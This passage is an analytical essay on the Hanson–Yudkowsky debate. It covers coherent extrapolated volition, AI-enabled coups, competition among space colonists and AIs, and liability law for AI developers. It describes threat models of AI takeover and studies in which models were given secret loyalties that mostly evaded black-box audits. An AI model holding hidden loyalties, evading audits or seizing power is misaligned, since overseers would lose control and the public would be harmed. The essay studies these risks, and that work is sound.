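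The AI then looks for coherence, which is strong agreement between many people's volitions when those volitions are clear and predictable and nobody strongly opposes them. Strength and clarity matter as well as numbers, so a weak and muddled preference among 60 per cent of people could lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require much more agreement to steer people towards something than to stop them from doing something. If our distant descendants would very probably attach huge value to cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, the AI should not make people fill their lives with cheesecake. It should probably stop them from destroying the cheesecakes that exist, though. Where it can't predict what people will come to want, it should leave the options open.

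Finally, the AI uses what it has found to rewrite itself. Yudkowsky called the whole procedure an "initial dynamic" because its purpose is to find out what people would want to replace it. The replacement might be another AI, a legislature or a constitution. If people's volitions opposed having an AI act on them, the system would shut itself down. Yudkowsky guessed that the replacement would include a bill of rights, but he refused to write one himself because he expected that if he listed ten rights, at least three would be wrong.

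### Safeguards and admitted gaps

Most of the safeguards are meant to stop the AI from guessing and the programmers from meddling. If people's volitions are too chaotic to predict, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or else shut down. Yudkowsky wrote of the programmers' powers that "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." They may stop the project at any point before the last decision, but if they adjust a running system until they like its answer, they are taking over the world. They may try perhaps three definitions of volition, because a team that tries sixteen is just picking the answer it wants.

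They might also appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no. Yudkowsky wasn't sure the judge would be necessary, and he worried that a shocked judge could veto a good future. Even the best future will contain something that horrifies people today, much as the America of 2000 would have horrified Americans in 1800.

Yudkowsky admitted to serious gaps in the paper. He said it became obsolete within two days because he had confused a way of finding out what people want with a description of a nice place to live. He decided the rules about degrees of agreement might not belong in the starting procedure, since they could make it too hard to replace the programmers' first attempt with something better. He didn't know whether people's volitions would agree enough. He also worried that a sufficiently detailed prediction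 of a person might itself be a person, and asked readers to raise the problem again in a year.

Yudkowsky's proposal doesn't guarantee that the private torture of captive minds would be forbidden. Suppose 80 per cent of people are still selfish after the AI has extrapolated their volitions. They might approve a rule that lets anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them, or vote to exclude the other 20 per cent from the procedure. Yudkowsky called this "a real possibility". He declined to rule it out because he thought a builder who tampers with the procedure to get the right result might as well abandon it. The gap bears directly on the debate with Hanson, because four years later Yudkowsky gave such torture as a reason for wanting global guarantees.

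### The pie and George Washington

Hanson doubted that an abstract procedure avoids the problem of imposing values. A man can love Suzy, he wrote, or kind, pretty, funny women in general, or whichever woman is selected by a panel of judges or even by a process that an AI designs, but "even very meta loves are loves." Yudkowsky wanted an AI that follows a process that considers many people's wishes. Hanson allowed that this might be a superior love, but said it was still Yudkowsky's and that many people would not be grateful to live under it.

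Yudkowsky objected to the word "love" because he thought it implied that he wanted everyone's considered wishes to come true in the same way that he liked cookies. He said his reason was fairness. He argued that someone who could take a whole pie but splits it three ways is not morally equivalent to someone who takes it all, even though splitting it shows that he values fairness. By Hanson's reasoning, he said, one might as well call George Washington a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

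Hanson was right that whoever builds the AI chooses the procedure, and Yudkowsky had written as much in 2004: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." But Yudkowsky was right that some choices favour the chooser more than others. He was a strong individualist, and he imagined a good superintelligence setting better rules for the world and then fading into the background. He said he was barred from programming even that preference into the AI. A builder who keeps to this rule is doing something quite different from Hanson's god-makers, who tell their creation to love their own families and friends.

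If every choice that affects other people is an imposition, doing nothing is also an imposition. Yudkowsky argued in his last post that a person with unlimited power who refuses to use it has still decided that the sick will remain sick. This argument applies only to someone who already has that power. It doesn't show that anyone should acquire it, and Hanson forecast that no one could.

### People who reject the procedure

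In his 2004 paper, Yudkowsky discusses several people who might reject the procedure. The easiest to answer is Dennis, who thinks fairness means that he should own the world. Yudkowsky replies that people who advise the builder may not name themselves in their advice. Dennis therefore could not ask for the world himself, and no one else would advise giving it to him.

A second case is a team of al-Qaeda programmers who are clever enough to build a friendly AI and afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building one. They can't tell him to follow the Qur'an, because he would ignore them. They could tell him not to trust his present opinions and to include the whole world's volitions, which is also the advice he would give them. Yudkowsky's answer depends on the programmers doubting themselves. A believer who is certain that scripture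 has settled the matter has no reason to accept a procedure in which a wiser version of himself might overrule it. Yudkowsky responds that if the believer's morality is so compelling, the AI's prediction will arrive at it too, but this just applies the procedure the believer rejects.

The most difficult objection came from a questioner who discovered during the exchange that he was a pure libertarian. He didn't want a larger share or power over anyone else, but he objected that other people's extrapolated wishes could coerce him. Yudkowsky replied that a builder who wrote libertarian rules into the AI would be imposing libertarianism on humankind. He also argued that a collective procedure could later give every individual independence, whereas one that began with separate individuals could never change its basic rules. He conceded that if libertarianism is correct, he would be wrong to design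 a procedure that allows coercion. The questioner thought he understood but still felt uncomfortable.

The pie comparison doesn't answer this man, because he denies that anyone should treat the world as one pie and decide how to cut it. The comparison with Washington is also weaker than it looks, because after Washington left office his opponents could keep fighting his successors or leave the country. Under the 2004 proposal, a person's refusal would be one wish among billions, and the AI would first predict whether he would still refuse if he were wiser. In dealings between people, Yudkowsky thought that if Fred has heard an argument and still disagrees, "that settles it". He allowed an AI to go further partly because human guesses about what a friend would want are unreliable. But someone may accept that the AI predicts him perfectly and still deny that this gives it any right to overrule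 him, so better forecasts would not settle the disagreement.

People who accept the general idea can still dispute whose wishes should count. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal on a website to which Yudkowsky contributed, gives every living person equal weight. It includes a reader's objection that some people might want to count every creature whose wishes the AI can extrapolate, or everyone who has ever lived, while a rich person might want weight to follow present influence. The reader added that equal weights are an odd way to avoid a fight over AI, because they greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators who could start one. Arbital replies that "the people who are still alive" is a simple group on which everyone in the present political process could settle, and that dead people and distant aliens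 cannot withdraw their support. This is a sensible basis for a bargain, but it depends partly on who is able to object, not only on fairness.

### Why Yudkowsky no longer proposes it as a first goal

Yudkowsky no longer endorses coherent extrapolated volition as the goal of the first very powerful AI. According to Arbital, the first should probably be a "Task AGI", which carries out a limited job that its operators give it. Coherent extrapolated volition is for a later system, and only if the builders are extremely confident that they can give an AI complicated goals. An AI that acts on humanity's volition has an open-ended mission, which is harder to make safe than a single task, and its goal is self-referential. Even "know more" is hard to define, so the builders might first need a system that reliably understands what they mean, running on top of another system that can learn goals. Getting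 all this right on the first attempt is improbable, according to Arbital.

The page had suggested that people's volitions might bargain under a scheme that Bostrom devised for weighing rival moral theories, in which each party would have a random chance of becoming dictator if the bargaining failed. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky discussed a flaw that Thomas Cederborg had pointed out in using random dictatorship as the starting point. Suppose 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, any other dictator would create a heaven, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Random dictatorship is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Getting nothing would be better, so the majority would gain by giving the 1 per cent all the resources in exchange for not creating hell. Yudkowsky agreed that this ruled out the starting point. He wrote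 that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, was not smart enough to carry out the proposal, and that it "probably wasn't a good move" for people of present-day intelligence, however long they deliberated.

Arbital also proposes a new answer to the problem of a selfish majority. The AI would first extrapolate everyone's volition, and then the volition of those who contributed to the project, which could accept or reject the first result as a whole. If the contributors' volition rejected it, the AI would try again, leaving out the parts of people that would act with no concern for others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors' volition rejected that result too, the system would shut down. In 2004 Yudkowsky had written that the programmers were "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else. The veto gives contributors a larger vote, even though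 they can only use it to block a result. This makes the outcome safer for people who share the contributors' horror of cruelty, but it also strengthens Hanson's complaint.

The change of plan has an even larger effect on who holds power. An AI built to act on humanity's volition would take orders from nobody once it was running. A Task AGI does what its operators tell it, so they would have decisive power at least until they built its successor. Arbital's plan is for the operators to agree in advance on what they will do next, and the world would have to trust them to keep that agreement.

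### "Acton is for humans"

Chris, the reader who was terrified of government with absolute power, had raised this problem under "Singletons Rule OK". He cited the nineteenth-century historian Lord Acton, who wrote that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. If one person controls a singleton, Chris argued, Acton's rule applies to that person. If a group controls it, the struggle to control the group becomes the most important struggle there is. He also saw no reason to trust that whoever wrote the first constitution would turn down the chance to be king, as George Washington had. He predicted that a tyrant would eventually seize control and, with command of AI and nanotechnology, leave little hope that freedom could ever revive.

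Yudkowsky replied that this was easy to answer, because "Acton is for humans". He argued that people evolved to enjoy and abuse power, but an AI would have this tendency only if something in its design produced it. He thought avoiding this was as easy as not growing pizza on a palm tree. A second reader sided with Chris, saying that corruption was still a risk even if power did not always corrupt.

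If Yudkowsky is right about AI, his reply rules out corruption only in the AI itself. Most of Chris's argument was about the humans who set it up, and Yudkowsky said in the same comment that trusting them was "not simple". Under his 2004 safeguards, the programmers choose the definition of volition, appoint the Last Judge and hold the off switch, and only their consciences prevent them from replacing the procedure with one that serves them. The safeguards protect humanity from the mistakes of honest builders, but a dishonest team would not use them.

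Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check the builders. When Hanson suggested that the world might destroy an AI that became visible halfway through a two-year rise, Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years was difficult but "hardly unheard-of". The builders might need such secrecy to succeed if rivals would attack, but it would also prevent outsiders from learning that the builders had changed their minds.

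### Checks on the builders

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how people could use AI to seize power. Today anyone who wants to take over a country needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, some of whom may refuse. If AI can do their work, that protection disappears. Leaders could replace their staff with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI that others then use, for instance in an army, or a few people could keep the most powerful capabilities for themselves. None of these routes requires a foom or an AI that seeks power. But people who seize power this way would have to rely heavily on their AI systems, which would make it easier for an AI with its own goals to take over.

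*AI-Enabled Coups* recommends audits for secret loyalties, access to powerful capabilities for several independent parties, and rules that forbid AI systems to help with coups. It therefore adds people outside the project who can notice and object, which Yudkowsky's reply to Chris lacked.

The evidence on audits is discouraging so far. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), researchers gave secret loyalties to models of three sizes, then tested them with a range of auditing methods that examine only a model's outward behavior. Auditors worked with five levels of access and information. They did better when they knew whom the model was loyal to, but they still found few of the loyalties. Monitoring the training data worked much better, reliably identifying the examples that had planted the loyalty. Such monitoring could catch a rogue employee or an outside saboteur, but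 it would be much less useful against the leaders of a secret project, who control both the data and the people who inspect it.

Developers have also written rules about how people may use their models. According to *PowerBench* (2026), Anthropic's policies prohibit help with the illegitimate concentration of power, and OpenAI's prohibit help with eroding civic participation. *PowerBench* measures how far models help users who seek to shift power, and whether this depends on who is asking, in which language, and whom the request affects. Such tests can show outsiders whether a company's public model treats its users even-handedly, but not what the company would do with a model it kept for itself.

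*PowerBench* also summarises how researchers have refined the idea of concentrated power. Stead and Hobbs (2026) define an extreme concentration as one in which a group acquires power, disempowers others and entrenches itself. The builders of a friendly AI would have to acquire enormous power, if only briefly. They would hope to avoid disempowering others or entrenching themselves by giving everyone's wishes weight and letting the system replace itself. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) describe how a distribution of power can become locked in, because those who hold power shape the institutions that keep it. That makes the period before the builders hand over power the most dangerous.

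Dividing up control does not remove the danger by itself. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026), which traces six AI systems in countries including the United States and China, finds that both centralised and fragmented systems can contribute to authoritarian rule. Security and military institutions often run centralised systems without formal oversight, while in fragmented systems nobody is clearly accountable. Human supervision also fails when the people responsible for it don't comply. These existing government systems are very different from a singleton, but they are evidence against a general rule that spreading control makes AI safe.

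They don't show that concentrated power must end in disaster either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that anyone who predicts catastrophe from concentration has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available corrections fail. Chris's explanation was that a tyrant would eventually take control and that nobody could then remove him. The claim that nobody could remove him is strong for a singleton as Bostrom defined it. Whether a tyrant could take control in the first place depends on whether people keep control of the AI after they build it, and for how long. Under the 2004 plan they would give it up almost at once, while under Yudkowsky's later plan they would keep it until a second AI was ready.

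## What competition without a common authority would cost

Yudkowsky's later plan leaves a few people in control of a very powerful AI for a time, so the case for taking that risk depends partly on how bad the alternative would be. In *Singletons Rule OK*, Yudkowsky (2008) gave three reasons for finding a future without a singleton abhorrent. Independent powers that can attack one another will devote enormous resources to defence and deterrence. With no central system of property rights, colonists will race to claim the universe, and those who put everything into expansion will crowd out the rest. If an owner tortures captive minds inside his own territory, nobody will be able to stop him.

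### Defence, deterrence and the private torturer

Yudkowsky measured the loss from defence in negentropy, the order in matter and energy that makes useful work possible. The universe holds a limited amount, and whatever a power uses for shields and weapons cannot support happy lives. Each power bears this loss even if nobody ever attacks. One reader objected that a tropical rainforest looks peaceful most of the time. Another replied that a tree's bark is armour against insects and that its trunk exists to lift its leaves above those of its neighbours. If trees could agree to stay short, they would catch the same sunlight and save most of their wood.

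How much the powers waste depends on whether attack or defence takes more resources. *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson, 2008), a chapter about our descendants a million years from now, assumes that even a moderately developed settlement can repel an invasion with far fewer resources than the invader needs, because travel between stars takes so many. The chapter allows that weapons which destroy a settlement from a distance, without capturing it, might be within an attacker's means. Russell, the reader who wanted neighbours to use star-powered lasers to stop a torturer, thought that physics strongly favours the attacker and that mirrors would not protect a target from a strong enough beam.

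Whether a star system can be defended also affects whether outsiders can stop torture inside it. Yudkowsky imagined an owner who tortures a septillion (10²⁴) captive minds in a system defended against all rescuers. If such a defence is possible, the neighbours cannot make the owner stop, but they also have little to fear from one another and need few arms. If Russell's lasers work, the neighbours can threaten the torturer, but they can also threaten one another, so all of them must maintain a deterrent. Military waste is therefore likely to be greatest where outsiders can most easily stop the torture.

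Russell also doubted that the torturer could fill a star system with victims in secret, without subcontractors or anything else that might leave a trace. But a mind that can copy itself may not need subcontractors.

### How colonists burn the commons

Yudkowsky took his argument about expansion from Hanson's own work. In *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, Hanson (1998) wanted to replace astronomers' intuitions about how alien societies behave with economic theory. He pictured space as a desert with scattered oases, such as stars. A colony begins when a seed, a craft that can build an economy out of local materials, lands at an oasis. The colony grows, then launches its own seeds towards oases further out. Hanson assumed that the first seed to land keeps the oasis, since it is hard to see how anyone could enforce property rights against settlers moving at a large fraction of light speed. Colonists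 choose which oases to aim for, how long to grow, how many seeds to launch, and each seed's range, speed and protection.

Suppose a colony has resources R when it launches, each seed uses C of them, and one in A seeds survives the journey on average. The colony can launch R/C seeds and expect G = R/(CA) of them to arrive. Waiting longer raises R, and flying further raises A. If each generation covers distance x in time T, the colonists advance at speed x/T. The colonists at the front are those who make x/T as large as possible while keeping G at 1 or more.

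At the front, G, the average number of successful daughters per colony, settles at exactly 1. If every colony there produced two, some of its descendants could launch a little earlier or fly a little further, still replace themselves, and become the new front. This continues until nobody can go any faster without dying out, so a colony may launch a trillion seeds and expect only one of them to found a new colony. Hanson also calculated that when the risk per light year is constant, halving it reduces A, the number of seeds launched per success, to its square root. A trillion ordinary seeds would therefore do as well as a million seeds that are twice as hard to destroy, or a thousand that are twice as hard again.

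Most colonists fall behind because some journeys take longer than others. Hanson assumed that they keep their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry after the front instead of building lasting civilisations where they are. They accept poorer oases and stay longer at each, but they won't accept growth below a certain rate. He compared this to a wildfire that burns the easy kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks mostly untouched. The colonists turn the resources that support fast growth into seeds, nearly all of which are lost, and leave many of the resources that support only slower growth unused. By Yudkowsky's standard they waste both kinds of resource, since neither supports good lives.

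Hanson hoped the model might explain why astronomers see no aliens. A wave of colonists could have passed through our region long ago and missed a few systems such as ours. He cited a survey of 230 nearby stars like the Sun, which found that surrounding matter intercepts less than one per cent of each star's light. But he granted that there is nothing to explain if star systems almost never give rise to expanding civilisations. The model also predicts a wall of new colonisation at some distance from us, which nobody had observed. An empty sky is therefore very weak evidence for the model, and Yudkowsky's use of the model depends on whether its assumptions are right.

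When Hanson announced the paper on a mailing list in March 1998, he said the race happens when settlers have no enforceable property rights in unclaimed oases. In the 2008 debate he relied on shared systems of peace and property to keep competition from becoming destructive, but his own model describes a frontier those systems do not reach. Yudkowsky's remedy was a central system that sells the universe to the highest bidder, so even someone who admires markets might want a common authority at the frontier.

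Wei Dai, a computer engineer on the same mailing list, asked whether the settlers could enforce rights themselves. Hanson replied that the resources needed to catch anyone who slips ahead of the wave of settlement grow roughly exponentially with the lead. They agreed that the enforcers would have to be other colonists in the same area. Dai also suggested that if large regions cooperated internally, they would race only at their borders and might leave their interiors relatively untouched. Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay that way for long, and thought each region would still fear falling too far behind its neighbours.

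### Life at the frontier and behind it

In Hanson's 2008 chapter, frontier colonists in such a wave have no luxuries after hundreds of thousands of years of racing, because anyone who spent resources on them has fallen behind. Their lives are as hard as those of most wild plants and animals, or of most people who have lived at subsistence level. Hanson thought they could still find value, nobility and happiness. Yudkowsky called the same prospect degeneration. A reader thought this was a strange word for people with amazing technology who travel at nearly the speed of light.

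According to the chapter, a central authority can keep control while the economy near Earth is still growing or innovating quickly, because it can send richer and more advanced ships to overrun anyone who leaves without permission. Once growth slows and technology stops improving, the early leavers stay ahead. After enough colonists with different aims have got far enough away, the authority can no longer threaten or reward them effectively. Hanson also considered a strong, stable government that might ensure for a million years that all the colonists have nearly the same personality and prevent any variation in their neighbours and descendants. That personality, rather than competition, could then determine how they settle space.

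In 1998 Hanson emphasised how empty the region behind the frontier might be, but by 2008 he thought it more likely to be full of life. A lineage can stay competitive at the front for a long time even if it occasionally diverts a tiny fraction of its resources to oases that have fallen far behind. The colonists who stay there develop the oasis, resettle their neighbourhood and repel later arrivals. Competition selects only weakly against staying put, so the stayers' way of life depends largely on chance. Most of settled space eventually lies far behind the frontier, so this is one of the best reasons to doubt Yudkowsky's claim that nearly all agents would become "rapacious hardscrapple frontier replicators", even though Hanson also supplied the evidence for that claim.

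Hanson estimated at least a 5 per cent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 per cent of our descendants. He wrote that he was not praising or criticising this future to change its likelihood, and that his reaction to it had to depend on "the other realistic options on the table". Yudkowsky accepted that writing about such futures doesn't mean approving of them, but he still suspected that Hanson's emotional commitments were opposed to his own. The chapter cannot settle whether Yudkowsky was right, because Hanson did not compare the frontier with a singleton. Hanson described lives without luxury in a neutral tone and the prospect of total war with horror, which suggests that he feared war more than poverty, but doesn't show that he would prefer the frontier to a benevolent singleton.

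### What competition might remove

Bostrom had applied a similar argument to minds in "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004). He imagined that digital minds might hand over one function after another to specialised programs that do the job more cheaply, until the economy is highly productive and nobody in it is conscious. He also imagined minds that stay conscious but lose play, humour and everything else that does not help them compete. He argued that under some conditions the only remedy would be a globally coordinated policy that changes which kinds of mind do well. These losses could happen without space travel, in the em economy that Hanson expected on Earth, because a firm could copy whichever workers produce the most.

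Alexander (2014), in *Meditations on Moloch*, found the same pattern in ordinary life and called it a multipolar trap. Competitors pursue one goal, and one of them gains an advantage by sacrificing something else of value. The others have to do the same, so they all end up in the same relative position as before but worse off. He named the process after Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. One of his examples was Las Vegas, which exists because people respond to rewards in predictably biased ways, not because anybody judged it good for them. He considered an authoritarian society that shuts out such pressures, but thought it probably could not compete with unconstrained foreign civilisations. He hoped instead for a "Gardener", an entity that optimises for human values and can defeat Moloch, which is very close to what Yudkowsky wanted from a friendly AI.

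*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, an essay replying to Alexander, argues that he seems to assume people are completely selfish, and that niceness can win if they are only 95 per cent selfish. This is a good objection to his account of present-day people, who often keep promises or punish cheats even when this leaves them somewhat worse off. It is weaker against Hanson and Bostrom, who were asking whether the unselfish 5 per cent would survive many rounds of competition in which it is a disadvantage.

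### How many rounds selection gets

A small difference in growth rate becomes large over many rounds. Suppose, for illustration, that two lineages start with equal shares and grow to fill 10²² stars, which takes about 73 doublings (2⁷³ ≈ 10²²). One lineage doubles in each round. The other uses a little of its resources for things it enjoys and multiplies by 1.9. After 73 rounds it has 0.95⁷³, or 2.4 per cent, as many descendants as its rival, so its share has fallen from half to about 2 per cent. If it had multiplied by 1.98, its share would still be about a third.

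| Rounds | Share left to a lineage that grows 1 per cent less per round | Share left to a lineage that grows 5 per cent less per round |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49.5% | 47.4% |
| 73 | 32% | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% | practically nothing |

Russell suggested in the comments on Yudkowsky's post that colonisation might involve too few generations for hardscrapple replicators to evolve at all, because the base-2 logarithm of the number of stars is quite small. If each generation doubles, he is partly right. Over 73 doublings, selection almost eliminates a lineage that gives up 5 per cent of its growth, but one that gives up 1 per cent keeps a large share.

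In Hanson's model, however, the number to count is generations rather than doublings, because each colony at the front has only one successful daughter on average, so the front moves outwards without doubling. Settlers crossing 50,000 light years in hops of 50 light years would need 1,000 generations. A lineage that spends 1 per cent of its resources on things other than expansion and still keeps pace leaves 0.99 daughters per colony where its rivals leave 1, and by the end it has practically disappeared from the front.

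Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute have described settlement in far fewer steps. *Space races* points out that settlement distances in Hanson's model are small, so evolutionary pressure has many generations in which to work, whereas the paper's own long-range model has few. *Eternity in six hours* considers colonists who travel directly between galaxies and send probes to far more destinations at once than earlier studies had assumed. If a civilisation can settle every galaxy it will ever reach in two or three rounds, even a lineage that gives up 5 per cent each time keeps more than 85 per cent of its share.

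The strength of selection depends partly on how far a craft can travel without stopping. Hanson assumed in his 2008 chapter that no seed could reliably and rapidly cross a million light years in one voyage. Nobody knows whether that will be true of the best craft that physics allows, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone's view of central authority.

### Expanding first and enjoying later

The example also assumes that good aims hold a lineage back in every round. Shulman argued a few years after the debate that they do not. He imagined two civilisations that begin expanding at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill star systems with people leading rich, happy lives, and the Locusts want only to expand. The Eudaimonians can expand just as the Locusts do until they get to the farthest galaxies they can reach, and only then start creating happy lives.

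The Eudaimonians still have to carry their instructions for the later stage, but Shulman thought this would slow them very little. A probe already needs an enormous store of data to navigate and build factories, and the extra instructions might increase it by one part in a billion. Engines, shields and machinery weigh far more than the data, so the instructions might slow the probe by only one part in a trillion. At that rate, the Eudaimonians would fall a hundredth of a light year behind while the Locusts travelled ten billion light years, which is much less than the random differences caused by impacts and uneven distances between stars. Because space is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are reachable, so the race would end before such a small handicap mattered.

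Shulman also thought that selection would have less new variation to act on than it does in animals. Digital minds can compare copies of their instructions and correct errors, so many fewer of their descendants should depart from the original aims. This helps the Eudaimonians keep their values, but it doesn't protect them from Locusts who were there from the beginning.

In a comment on the argument, Hanson agreed that patient colonists who control a large fraction of the initial frontier can control a large fraction of the resources that remain unburned. He added that they need much foresight and self-control, since they must compete as aggressively as everyone else and use an oasis for their own purposes only after it has fallen too far behind to affect the race. Someone replied that it is easier to program a probe to be patient than to find a patient human. Another reader doubted that anyone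 would pay for probes whose eventual payload would not benefit the builder. Shulman thought people would be more willing to support a project that promised to create something they valued than one that only made more Locusts.

Shulman's argument is strong against the claim that competition replaces good aims with the desire to expand, but weaker against the claim that competition wastes resources. The Eudaimonians must also burn resources whenever doing so noticeably speeds them up. They can stop earlier than the Locusts, since they have no reason to burn the last oases they reach, but by then they have lost some of what they hoped to use. Shulman reckoned that an even split of the universe with no waste could be half as good as a Eudaimonian monopoly, so competition would still make the outcome worse, though by much less than Yudkowsky feared.

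### Can people copy the winning strategy?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano extended this argument to competition with machines in "The Strategy-Stealing Assumption" (2019). The assumption is that a group of people can match whatever an AI with similar resources and alien goals might do to gain lasting influence, and decide later how to use that influence. Suppose people control 99 per cent of the world's resources when such an AI appears. They could divide into 99 groups, each as strong as the AI and using its best strategy. Each group should do as well as the AI, so people should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. Competition would then preserve the starting shares, and nobody would need a singleton to protect them.

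Christiano didn't think the assumption was exactly true, and he listed ways it could fail. To copy the AI's strategy, people need equally capable AIs that reliably share their aims, which nobody yet knows how to build. People also have needs that a machine does not, including a habitable planet during the competition. An AI that doesn't care whether the planet survives can make threats that people cannot credibly make in return. The assumption is about how much influence people keep, and whether powerful AIs would leave them alive is a separate question.

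In an online exchange with a researcher who hoped to keep AIs under human control, Dai objected that people who care about complicated things will move more slowly in a world where AI improves gradually and no single system takes over. He pictured AI advancing in spurts, each bringing a new kind of system that safety researchers can't fully prepare for because they don't yet know how it will work. Careful people have to wait until they can make the new system serve their aims. Others use it immediately, either because they think their values are simple enough to pass on easily or because they care only about short-term rewards, such as academic fame. Because AIs can be copied quickly, the careful people lose a large part of the new economy after even a short delay. They might keep all their property on Earth and still end up with a shrinking share of the future.

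If the careful people lost a tenth of their share at each of 20 advances, for example, they would keep 0.9²⁰, or 12 per cent, of their original share. This takes only a few rounds, unlike the race between the stars, because caution loses them so much in each round. Shulman's patient colonists would face the same loss before their first probe left, since they can expand at full speed only if they have already worked out how to give their probes goals that will last.

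Dai concluded that only a singleton could prevent this. The other researcher agreed that a singleton could help, as it can with any technological risk, by blocking a dangerous technology and slowing progress. But he thought this was very far from showing that nothing else would work. He wanted to bring serious safety work forward by much more than that work brought AI forward, to keep the delays short. Dai found it hard to see how anyone could speed up safety work enough, since each new design would create new problems. Neither had data on how long the delays would be. Dai's conclusion depends on their length, and a safety method that carried over from one design to the next would shorten them a great deal.

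### Ways to prevent an unchosen future

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Guive Assadi defines an evolutionary future as one in which competition takes the world in a direction almost no one would have chosen. His main historical example is farming. Farmers could feed more people from the same land than hunter-gatherers could, so they tended to win when growing populations fought over territory. Over thousands of years, the hunter-gatherers had to move away, die or become farmers. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than the people they replaced. Nobody chose this change for humankind, and nobody at the time could have stopped it.

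Hanson had used the same change as an example in "Two Visions Of Heritage". He emphasises those who inherit the new way of life, while Assadi emphasises those who lost the old one, though Assadi leaves open how good or bad an evolutionary future would be. People who are glad that farming spread have some reason to trust competition, but they are also judging as descendants of the winners.

Assadi argues that recent history may make competition look weaker than it will be later. People today are far richer than they need to be to survive, so they can keep customs that put them at a disadvantage. Technology also changes so fast that one set of practices rarely has time to eliminate the others. If growth and invention eventually reach their limits, population may rise until most people are poor again, and selection will have enough time to eliminate less competitive practices. This is a reason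 not to judge competition among future minds by competition among today's firms, as Hanson usually did.

Assadi sees three things that could stop an evolutionary future. A world government could ban practices that give a competitive advantage but make the world worse. Separate powers could agree to enforce such limits on one another. Or defence could become so much easier than attack that each community can ignore what its rivals are doing. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, an evolutionary future is at least as likely as all three being missing. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 30 per cent chance of arising if the ones before it have not. The chance that all three are missing is then 0.7³, or about 34 per cent. Assadi does not defend any particular figure, but he argues that a person has to be very confident about at least one of the three to dismiss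 the danger.

The possibility of agreement matters most to the Hanson–Yudkowsky debate because it could provide Yudkowsky's "stable global properties" without anyone in charge. Assadi takes one example from the political economist Elinor Ostrom. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya, in Turkey, limited the number of licences and divided the waters into numbered places. They drew lots for their starting places and moved along by one place each day. They watched one another and enforced the rules themselves. Governments have also jointly limited the chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

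Such agreements are harder to reach between states that distrust one another. Assadi identifies two obstacles that would remain even if the leaders were perfectly rational. The parties may have different information about how strong each is, and they may be unable to assure each other that they will keep a promise. For instance, a state that proved it could strike back after a nuclear attack might reveal where its weapons are. He suggests that cryptographic proofs could one day let a state prove such a fact without revealing anything else, and that reliable lie detectors could show whether a leader means what he says. Both would help with the missing information, but an honest leader may still change his mind or lose office to someone who won't keep the promise.

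Assadi calls it plausible that losing what people value through competition is a risk on the scale of extinction, but he does not conclude that people should build a world government. He says that trying to prevent the loss might be futile or might create serious dangers of its own. Chris's tyrant and Hanson's total war are examples of such dangers. A world government also might not last long enough. Even if it ruled for a million years before breaking up into rival states, it would have governed for only a tiny part of the time that Earth can support life. Distance would make agreements between settlers harder to enforce than those between the fishers of Alanya, who could see who was in the wrong place and meet him in the harbour. Settlers who left at nearly the speed of light would not return, so any agreement about how to share the stars would have to bind them before they went.

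## Could law and property protect people among competing AIs?

Hanson thought people could be safe on Earth without an authority over the whole world. He expected them to live among far more capable machines much as pensioners live among younger and stronger people, who respect pensioners' property because everyone relies on the same law. Yudkowsky expected the machines to rewrite the law so that it no longer protected people.

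### Why selfish AIs might keep the peace

Hanson (2008), in *Wrapping Up*, began with how people cooperate now. Evolution gave them ways of bonding in pairs and small groups, but these do little to explain why strangers trade across the world. Hanson gave three reasons for that trade. People dislike risk, they mostly want the same resources, which a fight would destroy, and they can build institutions such as property rights that enforce deals that benefit both sides. Cooperation of this kind doesn't require affection. He wrote that he raises his own children because they share his values, but teaches other people's children because someone pays him.

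Hanson expected ems to behave in the same way, using courts and property to keep the peace among themselves. Exterminating humans would threaten those institutions, so ems would leave humans alone mainly for their own sake. In "Are AIs Homo Economicus?", two days later, he extended the argument to other AIs. Economists usually model people as selfish, well informed and free of reasoning errors, so they can hardly tell whether the agents in their models are humans or machines. AIs might copy themselves, trade parts of their minds, and open their minds to inspection to prove that their promises are sincere. Truly selfish creatures would spend somewhat more on policing than people do, but he thought their global economy would survive.

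### The pit bull and the insurer

The law also has to deal with AIs that do harm. Hanson compared their developers to pit bull owners, whose neighbours should allow the dogs only if the owners can pay for any injuries. In the same way, developers should have to show, perhaps by buying insurance, that they could pay for the harm their AIs might plausibly do. Developers and insurers who feared a particular harm would then test for it and slow down where necessary. Regulators would not need to know in advance which designs were dangerous, because developers and insurers would have a financial reason to find out.

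This works best for harms that someone can afford to pay for. Suppose a developer and its insurer can pay at most $10 billion, and a new system has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but they expect to pay only $100 million, so they will take far too little care. If the AI takes over, nobody will be able to collect anything. Hanson also understood Yudkowsky to fear that developers, insurers, regulators and judges would all vastly underestimate the danger of a new AI. Premiums would then be too low even for harms that an insurer could cover.

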